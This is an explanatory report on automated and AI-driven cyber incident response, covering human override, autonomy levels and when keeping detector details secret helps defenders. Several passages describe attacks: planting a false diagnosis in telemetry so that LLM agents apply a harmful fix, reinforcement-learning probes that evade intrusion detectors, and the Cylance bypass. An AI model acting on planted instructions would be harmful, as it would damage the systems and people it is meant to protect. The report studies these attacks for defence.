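# Secrecy, disclosure and human override in AI-driven cyber incident response

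## How AI-driven incident response works

Incident response means detecting, investigating, containing and recovering from an intrusion into a computer system. In larger organisations, a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors systems for attacks, usually does this work. Software has done parts of it for decades. Firewalls drop traffic that matches a list, and scripts quarantine infected files. An automated response is a defensive action that a system carries out without a person approving that particular action. Machine learning has widened the range of automated responses because it can flag behaviour that nobody described in advance. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, widen it further because they can gather evidence from many sources and choose the next step.

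In a hypothetical case, a hospital's records server begins renaming thousands of files late on a Saturday. Ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment for the key, often does this. A data migration can do it too, and the hospital's management has approved one. The defensive system cuts the server off from the network within seconds. If the cause was ransomware, the system may have saved most of the records. If it was the migration, the emergency department has unnecessarily lost access to its patients' allergy and medication lists. This is wrongful containment, the containment of something legitimate that was mistaken for an attack.

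The doctor who cannot open a chart, the engineer running the migration and the hospital's board all have some claim to know why the system isolated the server, but a precise account of the trigger would also help the next attacker avoid it. The authority to stop the isolation might belong to the operator (the person on duty who watches the automated response), the hospital as system owner, or the supplier of the defensive product. Any of them would be exercising an override, a human act that stops or reverses an automated response, or forces one that the system did not take. Disclosure affects the use of overrides because an operator who does not know why the system isolated the server has little basis for reconnecting it.

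### From telemetry to recovery

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, groups the work on a live incident under three functions: detect, respond and recover. Three kinds of software can do parts of this work. A fixed rule, written by an expert, triggers an alert or an action when a condition is met. A statistical detector compares activity with a pattern learned from past data. An LLM agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can run a search or issue a command.

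A defensive system judges what is happening from telemetry, which consists of logs and measurements. On the hospital's server, a monitoring program records which processes start, which files they change and which connections they open. Another machine logs every sign-in, and a security information and event management (SIEM) system collects the records in one place. A fixed rule uses only the fields that its author named. A statistical detector also needs history, perhaps several weeks of ordinary nights on the server, before it can usefully judge what is unusual. An LLM agent can use material that the other two cannot, such as the wording of a change ticket or an email from the records department. All three depend on the logs arriving. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) points out that missing or inaccurate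 logs can hide an attacker's movement from one machine to the next.

For detection, the hospital might have a rule that raises an alert when one process renames more than 500 files in a minute. The rule is fast, takes little computing power and is easy to explain, but it raises an alert for both the migration and ransomware. A statistical detector scores how much the renaming differs from the server's usual Saturday activity. The score will be high in either case, because a migration is unusual too. Some detectors are trained on labelled examples of past attacks. Mohsin and colleagues describe a study in which such classifiers did well on known threats and worse on novel ones. LLM agents tend to start from an alert rather than watch the raw event stream, because running a large model over millions of events a day would be slow and expensive.

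Alerts come from people as well as machines, as when a hospital ward phones to say its charts will not open. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 respondents by a security training institute, found that 86% named alerts from endpoint security (software on individual machines) as a trigger for a response. Automated SIEM alerts followed at 78% and reports from users at 77%.

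Triage then separates the alerts that matter from the rest. NIST recommends a preliminary review to verify that an incident has occurred, followed by an estimate of its severity and urgency. Much of the difficulty comes from the volume of alerts. Mohsin and colleagues cite shares of false alerts ranging from 80% to 99% in different passages. That range is too wide to treat as a measurement, but even a good detector can produce shares this high when malicious events are rare. Suppose a million events occur in a day and ten are malicious. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others produces about 1,000 false alerts alongside nine true ones.

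A fixed rule ranks alerts by label, so the records server's alert goes to the top because the server is tagged "critical". A statistical model can rank alerts by how closely they resemble those that analysts have confirmed. An LLM agent can investigate by looking up which account started the renaming, checking whether the files still open, searching for a ransom note and finding the ticket that authorised the migration. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads the AI practice at the firm Dariel, told IT-Online that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making a judgement, and that an agent can do much of this work. He also warned that attackers may plant text where the agent will read it. In the hospital example, that text could be a forged migration ticket.

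The choice of response depends on more than whether an attack is under way. NIST lists possible factors such as the importance of the asset, the effect on operations and data, the stage the attacker has reached and the prospects of recovery. It also notes that restoring systems quickly can conflict with watching the attacker for longer. A rule-based system chooses its response by following a playbook, a prepared sequence of conditional steps, often run by a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform. If the playbook has no branch for approved migrations, the system takes the server offline. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, calls relying on experts to configure such rules error-prone and inefficient.

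A statistical detector produces a score, and whoever sets the threshold chooses the action. Hammar instead computes the response strategy itself. He builds an emulated copy of a network, gathers measurements from attacks on it, fits a mathematical model of attacker and defender, and searches in simulation for a strategy that stops attacks quickly while keeping services running. He then tests the strategy in the emulated network, because earlier systems with optimality guarantees had been evaluated only through mathematical analysis or simulation. In one formulation, the defender repeatedly chooses between watching and acting, and acts once the estimated probability of an intrusion passes a threshold.

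An LLM agent can weigh circumstances that no playbook author foresaw, but it can also be confidently wrong. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), about two-thirds of respondents reported that an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the previous twelve months. That figure covers AI tools of all kinds and does not isolate containment decisions, but it is still a reason to put limits outside the model. Slankamenac advises that an instruction in the prompt is not enough, and that an agent that must not disable a privileged account without approval should be able to do so only through an approval step.

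Containment, an action that limits the intrusion, works in much the same way however the decision was made. A command goes to the firewall, the monitoring program on the machine or the directory that manages accounts. A playbook runs its listed commands in order, while an agent can check whether a command worked and try another. Trying again helps the agent carry out a correct plan, but it spreads the damage if the plan is wrong.

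Recovery restores the affected systems. NIST advises organisations to set criteria for starting it and to consider the disruption that recovery itself may cause. At the hospital, staff might restore files from a backup, replace stolen passwords and return the server to the network. A rule can lift the isolation after a clean scan, a detector can monitor whether the server's behaviour has returned to its usual range, and an agent can draft the restoration plan and the incident report. If the renaming came only from the migration, staff mostly need to reconnect the server and find out where the transfer stopped.

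### What containment interrupts

Five actions account for much of everyday containment. They differ in how much legitimate work they stop and how much effort it takes to undo them.

| Action | What it interrupts | How an operator undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Traffic to and from that address, including innocent users who share it | Deletes the block; users reconnect |
| End a session | One signed-in user or program, with any unsaved work | Cannot revive the session, but the user can sign in again |
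| Isolate a machine | Every service the machine provides over the network; a link to the security console usually stays open | Sends one command, if that link still works; half-finished transfers need checking |
| Disable an account | New sign-ins by a person, or the scheduled jobs that run under a service account | Re-enables the account, then reruns the jobs that failed |
| Revoke credentials | Everything that relies on the password, key, token or certificate | Issues new credentials and installs them wherever the old ones were in use |

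Defenders often combine these actions because each leaves gaps. Disabling an account does not always end sessions already open under it, and ending a session achieves little if the attacker still has the password.

The table shows technical effort, which can be a poor guide to harm. Isolating a laptop and isolating the records server may take the same command and the same few seconds to reverse. But the laptop's owner loses only some work, while the emergency department may treat a patient without knowing about an allergy, which reconnecting the server does not undo. Slankamenac therefore wants an organisation's leadership to name the processes that must not be interrupted, and to accept that "maybe one or two percent" of actions elsewhere will be false positives that someone has to reverse by hand. He gives that figure as an illustration and cites no measurement for it.

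### How much a person approves

Mohsin and colleagues sort SOC automation into five levels, adapting the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. They attach to each level a range of a number *A*, for autonomy, between 0 and 1. Applied to the records server, the levels look like this:

- Level 0 (*A* near 0): an analyst reads the logs and isolates the server by hand.
- Level 1 (0.2–0.4): the system ranks the alert and recommends isolation; the analyst decides.
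- Level 2 (0.4–0.6): the system prepares the isolation and waits for the analyst to confirm it.
- Level 3 (0.7–0.8): the system isolates the server at once, while an analyst supervises and takes over the uncertain or novel cases.
- Level 4 (0.9–1.0): the system isolates the server, begins restoring it and writes the report; people set policy and audit the decisions periodically.

At Level 2, prior approval, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to accept it. At Level 3, supervised automation, the system acts at once, but a person can stop or reverse the action. At Level 4, full automation, the system acts and nobody is expected to follow each action as it happens. Mohsin and colleagues group Levels 2 and 3 together as "human-on-the-loop", which obscures the difference that matters most when an operator can't respond immediately, whether the server stays connected in the meantime.

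They also propose a formula for how much autonomy a task should have:

*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

Here *C* is the complexity of the task, *R* its risk and *T* the trust that analysts place in the system, each between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. Human involvement is *H* = 1 − *A*. Suppose the hospital weights complexity and risk at 0.5 each and scores the isolation of its records server at *C* = 0.6 and *R* = 0.9. With trust at 0.4, *A* is 0.55, which means prior approval. If trust rises to 0.7, *A* becomes 0.775, which means supervised automation, even though the server is just as important as before. At *T* = 1 the risk term drops to zero and the formula gives full autonomy however much is at stake, which is hard to accept for a hospital's records.

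In this model, trust is a weighted sum of how explainable the system is, how well it has performed and how little uncertainty surrounds it. A better explanation therefore raises trust, and higher trust reduces human involvement. The model accounts for explanations that persuade people they can safely delegate, but it omits the use that matters for an override, which is helping a person see that a particular isolation is a mistake. *Assume autonomy*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, argues that an analyst who approves automated decisions without context provides no meaningful oversight.

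Slankamenac's rule of thumb instead bases an agent's authority on the consequences of each action. The agent needs little or no approval for limited actions that are easy to undo, such as isolating one endpoint. It has less authority over actions that are harder to reverse or reach further, and some actions stay off-limits. One hospital could therefore use several levels of autonomy at once, with supervised automation for laptops and prior approval for the records server. In Mohsin and colleagues' example of Level 2, the platform similarly waits for confirmation before isolating critical servers or privileged accounts. A level also need not be permanent. According to Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's summary, NIST's draft includes defining the conditions for disabling AI autonomy during a response.

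### Extent of use in late 2026

AI is now common in SOCs, but AI that acts without approval is much less common. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow; the other users work with them informally. Bromiley surveyed 536 respondents, all from organisations that use AI or plan to, so the percentages are probably higher than they would be across all organisations. Of these respondents, 39% said they used AI for automated incident response, and 37% were confident in AI making incident response decisions without human interaction. Only 7% of those using AI called their deployment fully autonomous, and this figure refers to the whole deployment rather than to containment specifically.

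Darktrace, which sells AI-based defences and so has an interest in the answer, reports in an undated survey that 14% of security professionals let AI take some remediation actions independently, 70% require human approval first, and 13% let AI only recommend actions. If those proportions are roughly right, supervised or full automation is the exception. Many respondents probably left out the older automation in firewalls and playbooks, because they may not think of it as AI.

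British official sources treat automated response as a goal that still needs much work. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a notice from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) about joint work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists automating mitigation and response as one of three ways for defenders to use AI. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government account, describes a pilot that used frontier models to find software flaws. Although there was no live intruder to contain, the teams kept a human expert in the loop on anything that mattered. The NCSC is also planning a national capability called Cyber Shield. The Record reports that one of its functions, automated scanning of British networks, already exists in some form, but another, fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities, does not. It also reports that the NCSC has set no timeline for the programme.

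## What an attacker gains from knowing how the defence works

An attacker who knows how the hospital's defensive system works could use that knowledge in three ways. They could avoid detection, for example by encrypting files too slowly for the detector to react. They could feed the system false telemetry, so that it makes a wrong diagnosis and applies a harmful fix. Or they could imitate an attack, so that the system isolates a healthy records server and causes an outage itself. The same fact can be valuable for one of these purposes and almost worthless for another.

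### What each disclosure is worth

The table ranks six disclosures by how much they help an attacker avoid detection, from least to most. The ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement.

| What the attacker learns or obtains | Help in avoiding detection | Help in misleading the system | Help in provoking containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | Very little | Very little | Very little |
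| Which actions it takes | Some | Some | Much |
| Which signals it reads | Some | Much | Much |
| Its thresholds | Much | Some | Very little |
| Unlimited queries to the model | Very much | Much | Some |
| A working copy of the model | Very much | Much | Some |

Most attackers will assume that a hospital has some automated defence, so confirming it tells them little. The list of actions the system can take is more sensitive than it looks, because someone who wants the records server offline needs to know whether the system would isolate it without human approval. That matters more to them than any detail of the detector. Knowing which signals the system responds to would help an intruder disguise the behaviour that produces them, or help a saboteur fake that behaviour to trigger a response.

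Knowing an alert threshold helps an intruder avoid detection, but staying under it slows the attack. Suppose the hospital publishes its rule that more than 500 renamed files in a minute raise an alert. An intruder can keep to 500, but a single process would then need 20 hours to encrypt a server with 600,000 files, and somebody may well notice before it finishes. Keeping the number secret would make a cautious intruder go slower still and might catch a careless one. The number is almost useless to a saboteur, who wants to set off the alarm and can simply exceed any plausible limit.

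An attacker who can query the detector without limit can try many variations and see which ones it reacts to. With a working copy of the model, the attacker can do the same without failed attempts alerting anyone. The copy is an imperfect substitute because it may lack what the installed detector has learned about normal activity at this hospital on Saturday nights. Knowing the detector's overall error rate helps an attacker little because it does not show which behaviour went undetected.

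An automated response can itself also reveal what the system detects. When the system blocks an address within seconds of a probe, the attacker learns that it detected the probe. If nothing happens, the attacker learns less, because the probe may have raised an alert that an analyst hasn't read yet. A public feed of recent alerts would let the attacker check.

### Experiments on evasion

Researchers usually compare a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of a detector, with a grey-box attacker, who has some, and a black-box attacker, who has none. Attackers with the same label can differ greatly in what they know. The labels also don't specify whether the attacker can see how the detector classifies each attempt, although this matters a great deal.

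North, Kaluskar and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion*, ran three detectors on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. One detector was a collection of decision trees and the other two were neural networks. The detectors caught between 91.1% and 99.8% of an ordinary port scan, in which an intruder tries a machine's network ports to find out which services answer. A learning program then varied the timing and form of its probes over 10,000 attempts. Depending on the condition, the program saw none of the detector's 154 measurements, the 20 most important ones, or all 154. In every condition, it learned after each probe whether the detector had classified the probe as normal.

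The table gives the share of probes that evaded detection near the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Detector | No measurements visible | 20 visible | All 154 visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 92.9% | 61.9% | 76.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 84.3% | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Simpler neural network | 97.6% | 96.3% | 98.3% |

Knowing more helped attackers against the convolutional network and made almost no difference against the simpler one, but attackers who knew more did worse against the decision trees. Hiding the measurements did little good because attackers could learn enough from the detector's verdicts.

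The 61.9% is an average of runs that ranged from 37.8% to 84.2%. In two of the three runs without visible measurements, the program sent the same sequence of probes to all three detectors, so that column contains less independent evidence than it seems to. Evasion did not always help the attacker. Against the decision trees, the better-informed program shifted towards a type of probe that, as far as North and colleagues could tell, revealed nothing about which ports were open.

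These results cast doubt on the common assumption that white-box attacks set an upper bound on vulnerability. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) makes this assumption on the grounds that a model able to withstand such attacks will also resist less informed attackers. That holds for the best possible attacker, who can ignore unhelpful information, but it need not hold for a particular learning program with 10,000 attempts to learn how to use 154 numbers. The same paper altered the model's numerical inputs instead of real network traffic, and it acknowledges that some of those changes might be impossible on a network. North and colleagues avoided that problem by sending live probes.

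An attacker who gets no verdicts from the detector is in a weaker position. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) studies detectors that monitor a car's internal network. The white-box attacker had the detector's design, parameters and training data, the grey-box attacker had only the training data, and the black-box attacker had none of these. The grey-box and black-box attackers each trained a stand-in detector, disguised malicious messages until they evaded it, and then tried those messages on the real detector.

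Attackers with full knowledge reduced the detectors' performance by up to 60%, those with partial knowledge by up to 39% and those with no knowledge by up to 43%. Some disguises based on partial or no knowledge made the attack easier to detect. The attacker with no knowledge had an advantage that a real one might lack, because Longari and colleagues imitated data from a similar vehicle by splitting a single dataset between the stand-in and the target.

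*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) supports secrecy more strongly, although it tested statistical regression models, not intrusion detectors. One attacker had to guess at the model's training data and starting assumptions. This attacker did about as well as a fully informed one when making small changes to the input, but much worse when making larger changes. The less informed attacker never succeeded when the goal was to distort the model's whole range of predictions, not just the average.

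The experiments differ too much to combine their percentages, but secrecy helped the defender most when attackers had to prepare without feedback and least when they got a response to every attempt. The hospital would probably gain more by limiting what outsiders can learn from each attempt than by hiding the list of signals.

### False telemetry and provoked containment

An attacker may need to know even less to mislead a system. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked LLM agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems (AIOps, or AI for IT operations). These agents either propose a fix or carry it out themselves. The attacker had no prior knowledge of the agent or its underlying model, and did not know whether a person reviewed its proposals. They could reach only the public side of an application, such as the pages of an online shop,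 but used that access to plant a false explanation of a fault and a harmful remedy in the telemetry.

The researchers ran 180 trials with three applications, two agent designs, two language models and three kinds of harmful remedy, one of which was replacing a program with an older version that had known security flaws. On average, the agents adopted the attacker's remedy in 90% of trials. Another language model judged whether the agent's remedy matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

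Both language models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are old by the standards of late 2026. Current models may do better, but these trials don't measure by how much. GPT-4.1 resisted somewhat better than GPT-4o, but the attack still succeeded in 82.2% of trials when GPT-4.1 ran the more elaborate agent design. Cruder attacks, in which the planted text used standard tricks for overriding an agent's instructions, already failed in every trial, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of them.

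The agents often filled out the false explanation with accurate details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. Pasquini and colleagues worry that these details would make the proposal more convincing to a human reviewer and so weaken prior approval as a safeguard. They also cite earlier studies in which attackers misled automated cyber-defence agents, but those attackers had already compromised part of the target system.

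The harmful remedies in these trials weakened an application's security rather than isolating it, so the study is only indirect evidence about provoked containment. The way the attackers triggered an alert is still relevant to containment. They first had to cause more than 100 errors in a minute, but according to Pasquini and colleagues, the exact threshold did not directly affect the attack's success. An attacker can keep adding errors until the alert is triggered.

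At the hospital, a saboteur with some access to the records server could fake signs of ransomware there to make the system isolate it. They would need no working malware and would not have to deceive the system for long, because clinicians lose their charts as soon as the isolation begins. A secret threshold offers almost no protection against this, but limits on what the system may do alone offer more. If isolating the server requires prior approval, the saboteur must also convince the operator.

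Those limits are themselves sensitive, because a saboteur who knows which machines the system can isolate without approval knows where a false alarm would trigger isolation. An intruder could also use a list of the machines that the system must never isolate to choose where to operate with the least risk of interruption.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the Cylance bypass

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. People often shorten this to a warning against "security through obscurity". *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, interprets the principle as advice about which secrets to rely on. Keys make better secrets than algorithms for two reasons. Defenders can easily use different keys at different times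 and places, which limits the damage if one leaks. If the keys are random, defenders can also calculate how hard they are to guess, since a random 128-bit key, for example, has 2¹²⁸ possible values.

A learned detector has nothing quite like a key. Its owner would want to hide the decision boundary, which separates inputs the model classifies as malicious from those it classifies as normal. Unlike a randomly chosen key, the boundary results from training, so defenders can't calculate in the same way how many attempts an attacker needs to find a gap. Moving the boundary usually means retraining and retesting the model, which risks new false alarms. A supplier may also ship the same model to many customers, in which case a gap that works at one hospital works at the others.

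In 2019, researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber analysed an antivirus product from Cylance that used a neural network to tell malicious files from harmless ones. They found that its model had a strong bias in favour of a particular video game, and they used that bias to make malicious files look harmless without rewriting the malware. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes their claim that this worked on all of the top 10 malicious programs for May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

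CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the bypass a reported success rate of about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. According to SC Media, Cylance disputed the label "universal bypass". SC Media also noted that Skylight had not named the game used in the bypass.

Loeb (2019) reported in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight published its findings on 18 July without first informing Cylance. By 21 July, Cylance had distributed a patch that added checks for tampering and removed the features easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the specific bypass, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly allow others. Replacing a stolen key makes it useless to the thief, but the patch closed only one gap and left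 attackers with a method for finding similar ones, which was likely to work on other suppliers' products too.

Skylight was able to analyse Cylance's engine and model, which customers install on their own machines. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic because attackers cannot see inside a deployed detector. That argument is less convincing for installed products like Cylance's, though it may be fair for a model that runs only on the supplier's servers.

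Kerckhoffs's principle remains useful as a design goal. Pasquini and colleagues built a defence that filters telemetry before it reaches the agent, removing text an outsider could have written. They publicly released both the defence and the attack tool. In their tests, the defence blocked telemetry-based attacks without harming the agents' normal performance. It works by keeping the attacker's text away from the agent, so it does not depend on the attacker being unaware of it.

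Some parts of a detector could also work more like a key. North and colleagues suggest randomly changing thresholds as an idea for future research, but did not test it. The hospital could change a threshold quickly, but it would have few usable values to choose from. If the threshold is too low, false alerts overwhelm the analysts, and if it is too high, the detector misses attacks.

### Swire's model at the hospital

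The legal scholar Peter Swire tried to work out when secrecy helps. In an early version of his argument, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, he observed that nobody expects a military base to reveal its booby traps, while software developers often have to reveal a great deal before others will trust their code. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) explained the difference by how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Disclosure mainly helps defenders in his "open source" case and attackers in his "military" case. It helps both in the "information sharing" case and does little for either in the "public domain" case.

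Secrecy helps a defence most when the hidden feature does a lot to stop a first attack, attackers make few attempts, they learn little from each one, they do not share what they learn, and defenders can change the feature before the next attempt. The hospital's possible secrets include the commercial detection model it buys from a supplier and a decoy folder on the records server. No employee has any reason to open the folder, so any change to it triggers isolation.

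- *First attack.* The decoy works because the intruder does not know about it. The commercial model can still catch many people who know roughly how it works.
- *Number of attempts.* An intruder on the records server may get only one attempt before the system isolates it. Someone with a copy of the commercial product can test it thousands of times.
- *Learning.* After an isolation, the intruder knows that something gave them away but may not know that it was the decoy. Tests on a copy of the product give a clear answer each time.
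- *Communication.* News of one hospital's decoy has little value elsewhere. Attackers can reuse a gap in a widely sold product, and the CERT Coordination Center judged that even unsophisticated ones could exploit the Cylance flaw.
- *Alteration.* The hospital's staff can move the decoy in minutes. They have to wait for the supplier to retrain the model.

On all five counts, the hospital has better reason to hide the decoy than to rely on the commercial model staying secret. A warning about a gap in that model would fall under information sharing, because it would help both attackers and other hospitals.

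The security researcher Dave Aitel objected to Swire's model when it appeared. Aitel had argued that an attacker can run a program as often as necessary, and Swire replied that this is not always possible, as when the software runs on someone else's system. In *Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) answered that Swire was using "attack" to mean both analysing a program on one's own computer and breaking into someone else's network. The distinction matters for the hospital because attackers can study the commercial product elsewhere but can find the decoy only on the hospital's server. Aitel also complained that Swire never defined what makes secrecy "effective". The model alone cannot settle that because it ranks its variables only as high or low.

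### How long secrecy lasts

The case for secrecy is strongest against an intruder who is cut off after one wrong guess, because they have little opportunity to learn how the defence works. The main objection is that many attackers can probe the defence, so secrecy only delays them. A delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to find and remove the intruder, but there is little evidence about how long it lasts, and in most of that evidence the delay is measured in attempts rather than days.

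North and colleagues gave their program 10,000 probes, with pauses of 0.1 to 5 seconds, so the pauses alone would take from about 17 minutes to 14 hours. The program often needed much less time. Against the simpler neural network, the first probe in each round of 20 evaded detection in more than 95% of rounds.

A live network could be harder for the attacker than the experiment, in which every probe returned a verdict, the detector stayed the same and no operator could intervene. At the hospital, thousands of probes would also leave traces in the telemetry. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011) raised the possibility that a system could gain security by learning an attacker's methods from such queries. North and colleagues leave detectors that adapt during an attack for future work, so their result does not show how long the secrecy of such a detector would last.

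An attacker can shorten the delay by practising elsewhere, but not reliably. North and colleagues took strategies that their program had learned against one detector and tried them on a different one, and the success rate ranged from 0.4% to 99.8%. An attacker who prepares on the wrong product may therefore gain almost nothing. This gives the hospital a modest reason to keep its choice of product private, though the benefit disappears if the supplier names the hospital as a customer.

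The Cylance patch came three days after publication. That interval measures how quickly the supplier responded once the gap was public, but not how long the gap would otherwise have stayed secret or whether anyone had found it earlier.

Shostack, in *Swire on Disclosure*, warned that defenders who underestimate how much attackers learn from each attempt will make bad decisions, because they will assume that attackers are still weeks away from some discovery. Swire replied that this learning is often hard to estimate. Suppliers may also overstate the need for secrecy for commercial reasons, which Swire separated from security reasons in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. The hospital would do better to rely on secrets it can replace itself, such as the location of a decoy, and to assume that a determined attacker can learn how the commercial detector works.

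## What secrecy withholds and how disclosure can be limited

The hospital can hide the location of a decoy folder with almost no harm to its staff and patients. Keeping everything about the defence secret does them much more harm, because nobody outside the team that runs it can then tell how often it goes wrong.

### Who loses what

Suppose the system disables a visiting radiologist's account because she signed in from a hotel abroad. If she sees only that her account is unavailable, she won't know to mention that the hospital approved the trip, which would clear her. To contest the decision, she needs to know that an automated system locked her out, what kind of behaviour triggered the lockout, and whom to call, but she doesn't need the detector's threshold. Even the words "unusual sign-in location" would help a thief who had her password, so the hospital might withhold them until someone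 has confirmed her identity by phone.

The hospital, as system owner, has trouble comparing products. One supplier might advertise that only 0.2% of its containments are wrongful, while another reports five wrongful containments a year per 1,000 machines. If the first product carries out 4,000 containments a year on 1,000 machines, eight of them are wrongful, which is more than the second product's five. A buyer who doesn't know the number of containments can't make this comparison, and a trial lasting a few weeks may not include a single real intrusion.

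An auditor needs a complete list of what the system did. If she picks 300 containments at random and finds that none was wrongful, she can be 95% confident that the true rate of wrongful containments is below about 1%. She can conclude almost nothing from 300 that the supplier picked. She also needs the alerts that the system dismissed, since the attacks it missed don't appear in a list of containments.

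A legislature that pays for automated defence at a hundred hospitals must decide whether to extend, restrict or end the programme. If the agency in charge reports the attacks it stopped but not the clinics that the defence interrupted, members will make that decision without knowing what harm the programme did.

### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes an extreme version of this problem in *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay that preceded her 2025 book of the same name. She calls national security decision-making one black box, because classification hides it from most outsiders, and AI another, because even a system's programmers generally can't follow how it reached its recommendation. When an agency uses AI in classified decisions, outsiders can't see what officials did, and the officials can't fully explain it either.

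The hospital's own defence is a milder case because its supplier's secrets are commercial, and the hospital can bargain for access to them in the contract. If an intelligence agency ran the same software on hospital networks in a classified operation, both boxes would be present.

Faiza Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's programme on liberty and national security, reviewed Deeks's book in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025). According to her review, Deeks shows how the two kinds of opacity obstruct government lawyers and legislators. Lawyers struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially when a contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn how much autonomy a system had or why it failed, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Cyber operations are among Deeks's main examples. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*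 (Handrinos, 2026) reports on a lecture in which Deeks accepted that the United States and its allies will need to respond to attacks faster than people can, but warned that clashes between cyber tools could escalate into a conflict almost by accident.

Most of Deeks's remedies adapt existing procedures. Congress could pass a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the law that governs covert action, and require the president to approve the riskiest uses. It could also require regular reports, as it does for offensive cyber operations, and create a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. Inside the executive branch, lawyers would advise an agency before it adopts a tool, and several agencies would review high-risk tools together. Deeks also looks to allied governments, US states and technology companies. They sometimes see classified work because the government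 needs their help, but they often have legal or political commitments not to reveal it. Finally, she wants agencies to tell the public why they use AI and how they test it.

Patel agrees with much of this but doubts that some of it would work as described. Reporting rules for covert action assume separate, identifiable actions, but an AI system may run in the background all day. Members of Congress may lack the expertise to evaluate what they receive. Patel also thinks technology companies are unlikely to restrain agencies because they have pushed so hard for national security AI, and she warns that public explanations could become boilerplate.

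Her objection about continuous operation has less force for automated containment than for a task like intelligence analysis, because isolating a records server is a separate event with a time and a log entry. Congress would still have to choose a reporting threshold, because nobody could usefully read a notice for every blocked address. It could require a report whenever an automated response interrupts an essential service for more than an hour, and only totals for other responses.

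Patel would add more specific disclosures. Congress has already required the government to consider declassifying significant opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on secret surveillance requests. The public has learned from those opinions, even with redactions, how some programmes operate and whether agencies obeyed the rules. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 directed agencies to list their high-impact national security AI systems every year, and Patel suggests publishing unclassified summaries of those lists. Such lists are useful only if they are accurate, and an audit found that a much less secret list was inaccurate.

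### The audit of Homeland Security

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Between September 2022 and February 2024, it examined how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) accounts for the AI it uses in cybersecurity. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from DHS's public inventory of AI uses, which an executive order requires. The order exempts classified and sensitive uses, so the inventory covered only the uses that should have been easiest to describe.

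The department's technology office reviewed 79 candidate uses for the 2022 inventory and published 21, two of them for cybersecurity. One, Automated Scoring and Feedback, attached confidence scores to shared threat information. In July 2023, after several interviews and document requests, staff at the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told the auditors that it wasn't AI. The technology office had relied on each part of the department to describe its own systems correctly. The entry was still in the public inventory that November.

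The other system, Automated PII Detection, flags personally identifiable information in threat reports so that an analyst can remove it before CISA shares them. GAO checked the system against 11 practices from its framework for accountable AI. CISA had fully implemented four, including procedures for human review, and had partly or mostly implemented several others. The agency had no measure of whether the tool met its goal of speeding up information sharing, and the monitoring plan for the wider system had no procedures for this component.

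CISA had implemented neither of the two data practices. Officials couldn't document where the development data came from, because the people involved had left and CISA kept records for only three years. The officials thought the data might have included invented names, emails and Social Security numbers. They considered it adequate but knew of no assessment of its reliability.

The department accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations and said it had changed its review process for the inventory in autumn 2023. GAO's web page for the audit lists all eight as open but doesn't date that status. GAO updates the status only after confirming what the agency did, so DHS may have acted already, but the page records no confirmed correction. A year after the audit, the department's inspector general reported on its AI governance more broadly. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI,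 watchdog finds* (2025) reports that he praised steps such as appointing a chief AI officer and identified 20 areas that still needed work.

The audit shows that a public list can be of little use when nobody checks it. Outsiders could not tell from the inventory that half of its cybersecurity entries were wrong. Auditors with access to staff and documents found the errors, but they could not recover the missing data. A privacy filter is very different from a system that isolates servers, so the audit provides no evidence about wrongful containment.

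### Five audiences

Tiered disclosure means giving different audiences different amounts of detail about the same system. It avoids a single choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. For the hospital, or for an agency that defends many hospitals, the tiers might look like this:

| Audience | What it receives | How the information stays protected |
|---|---|---|
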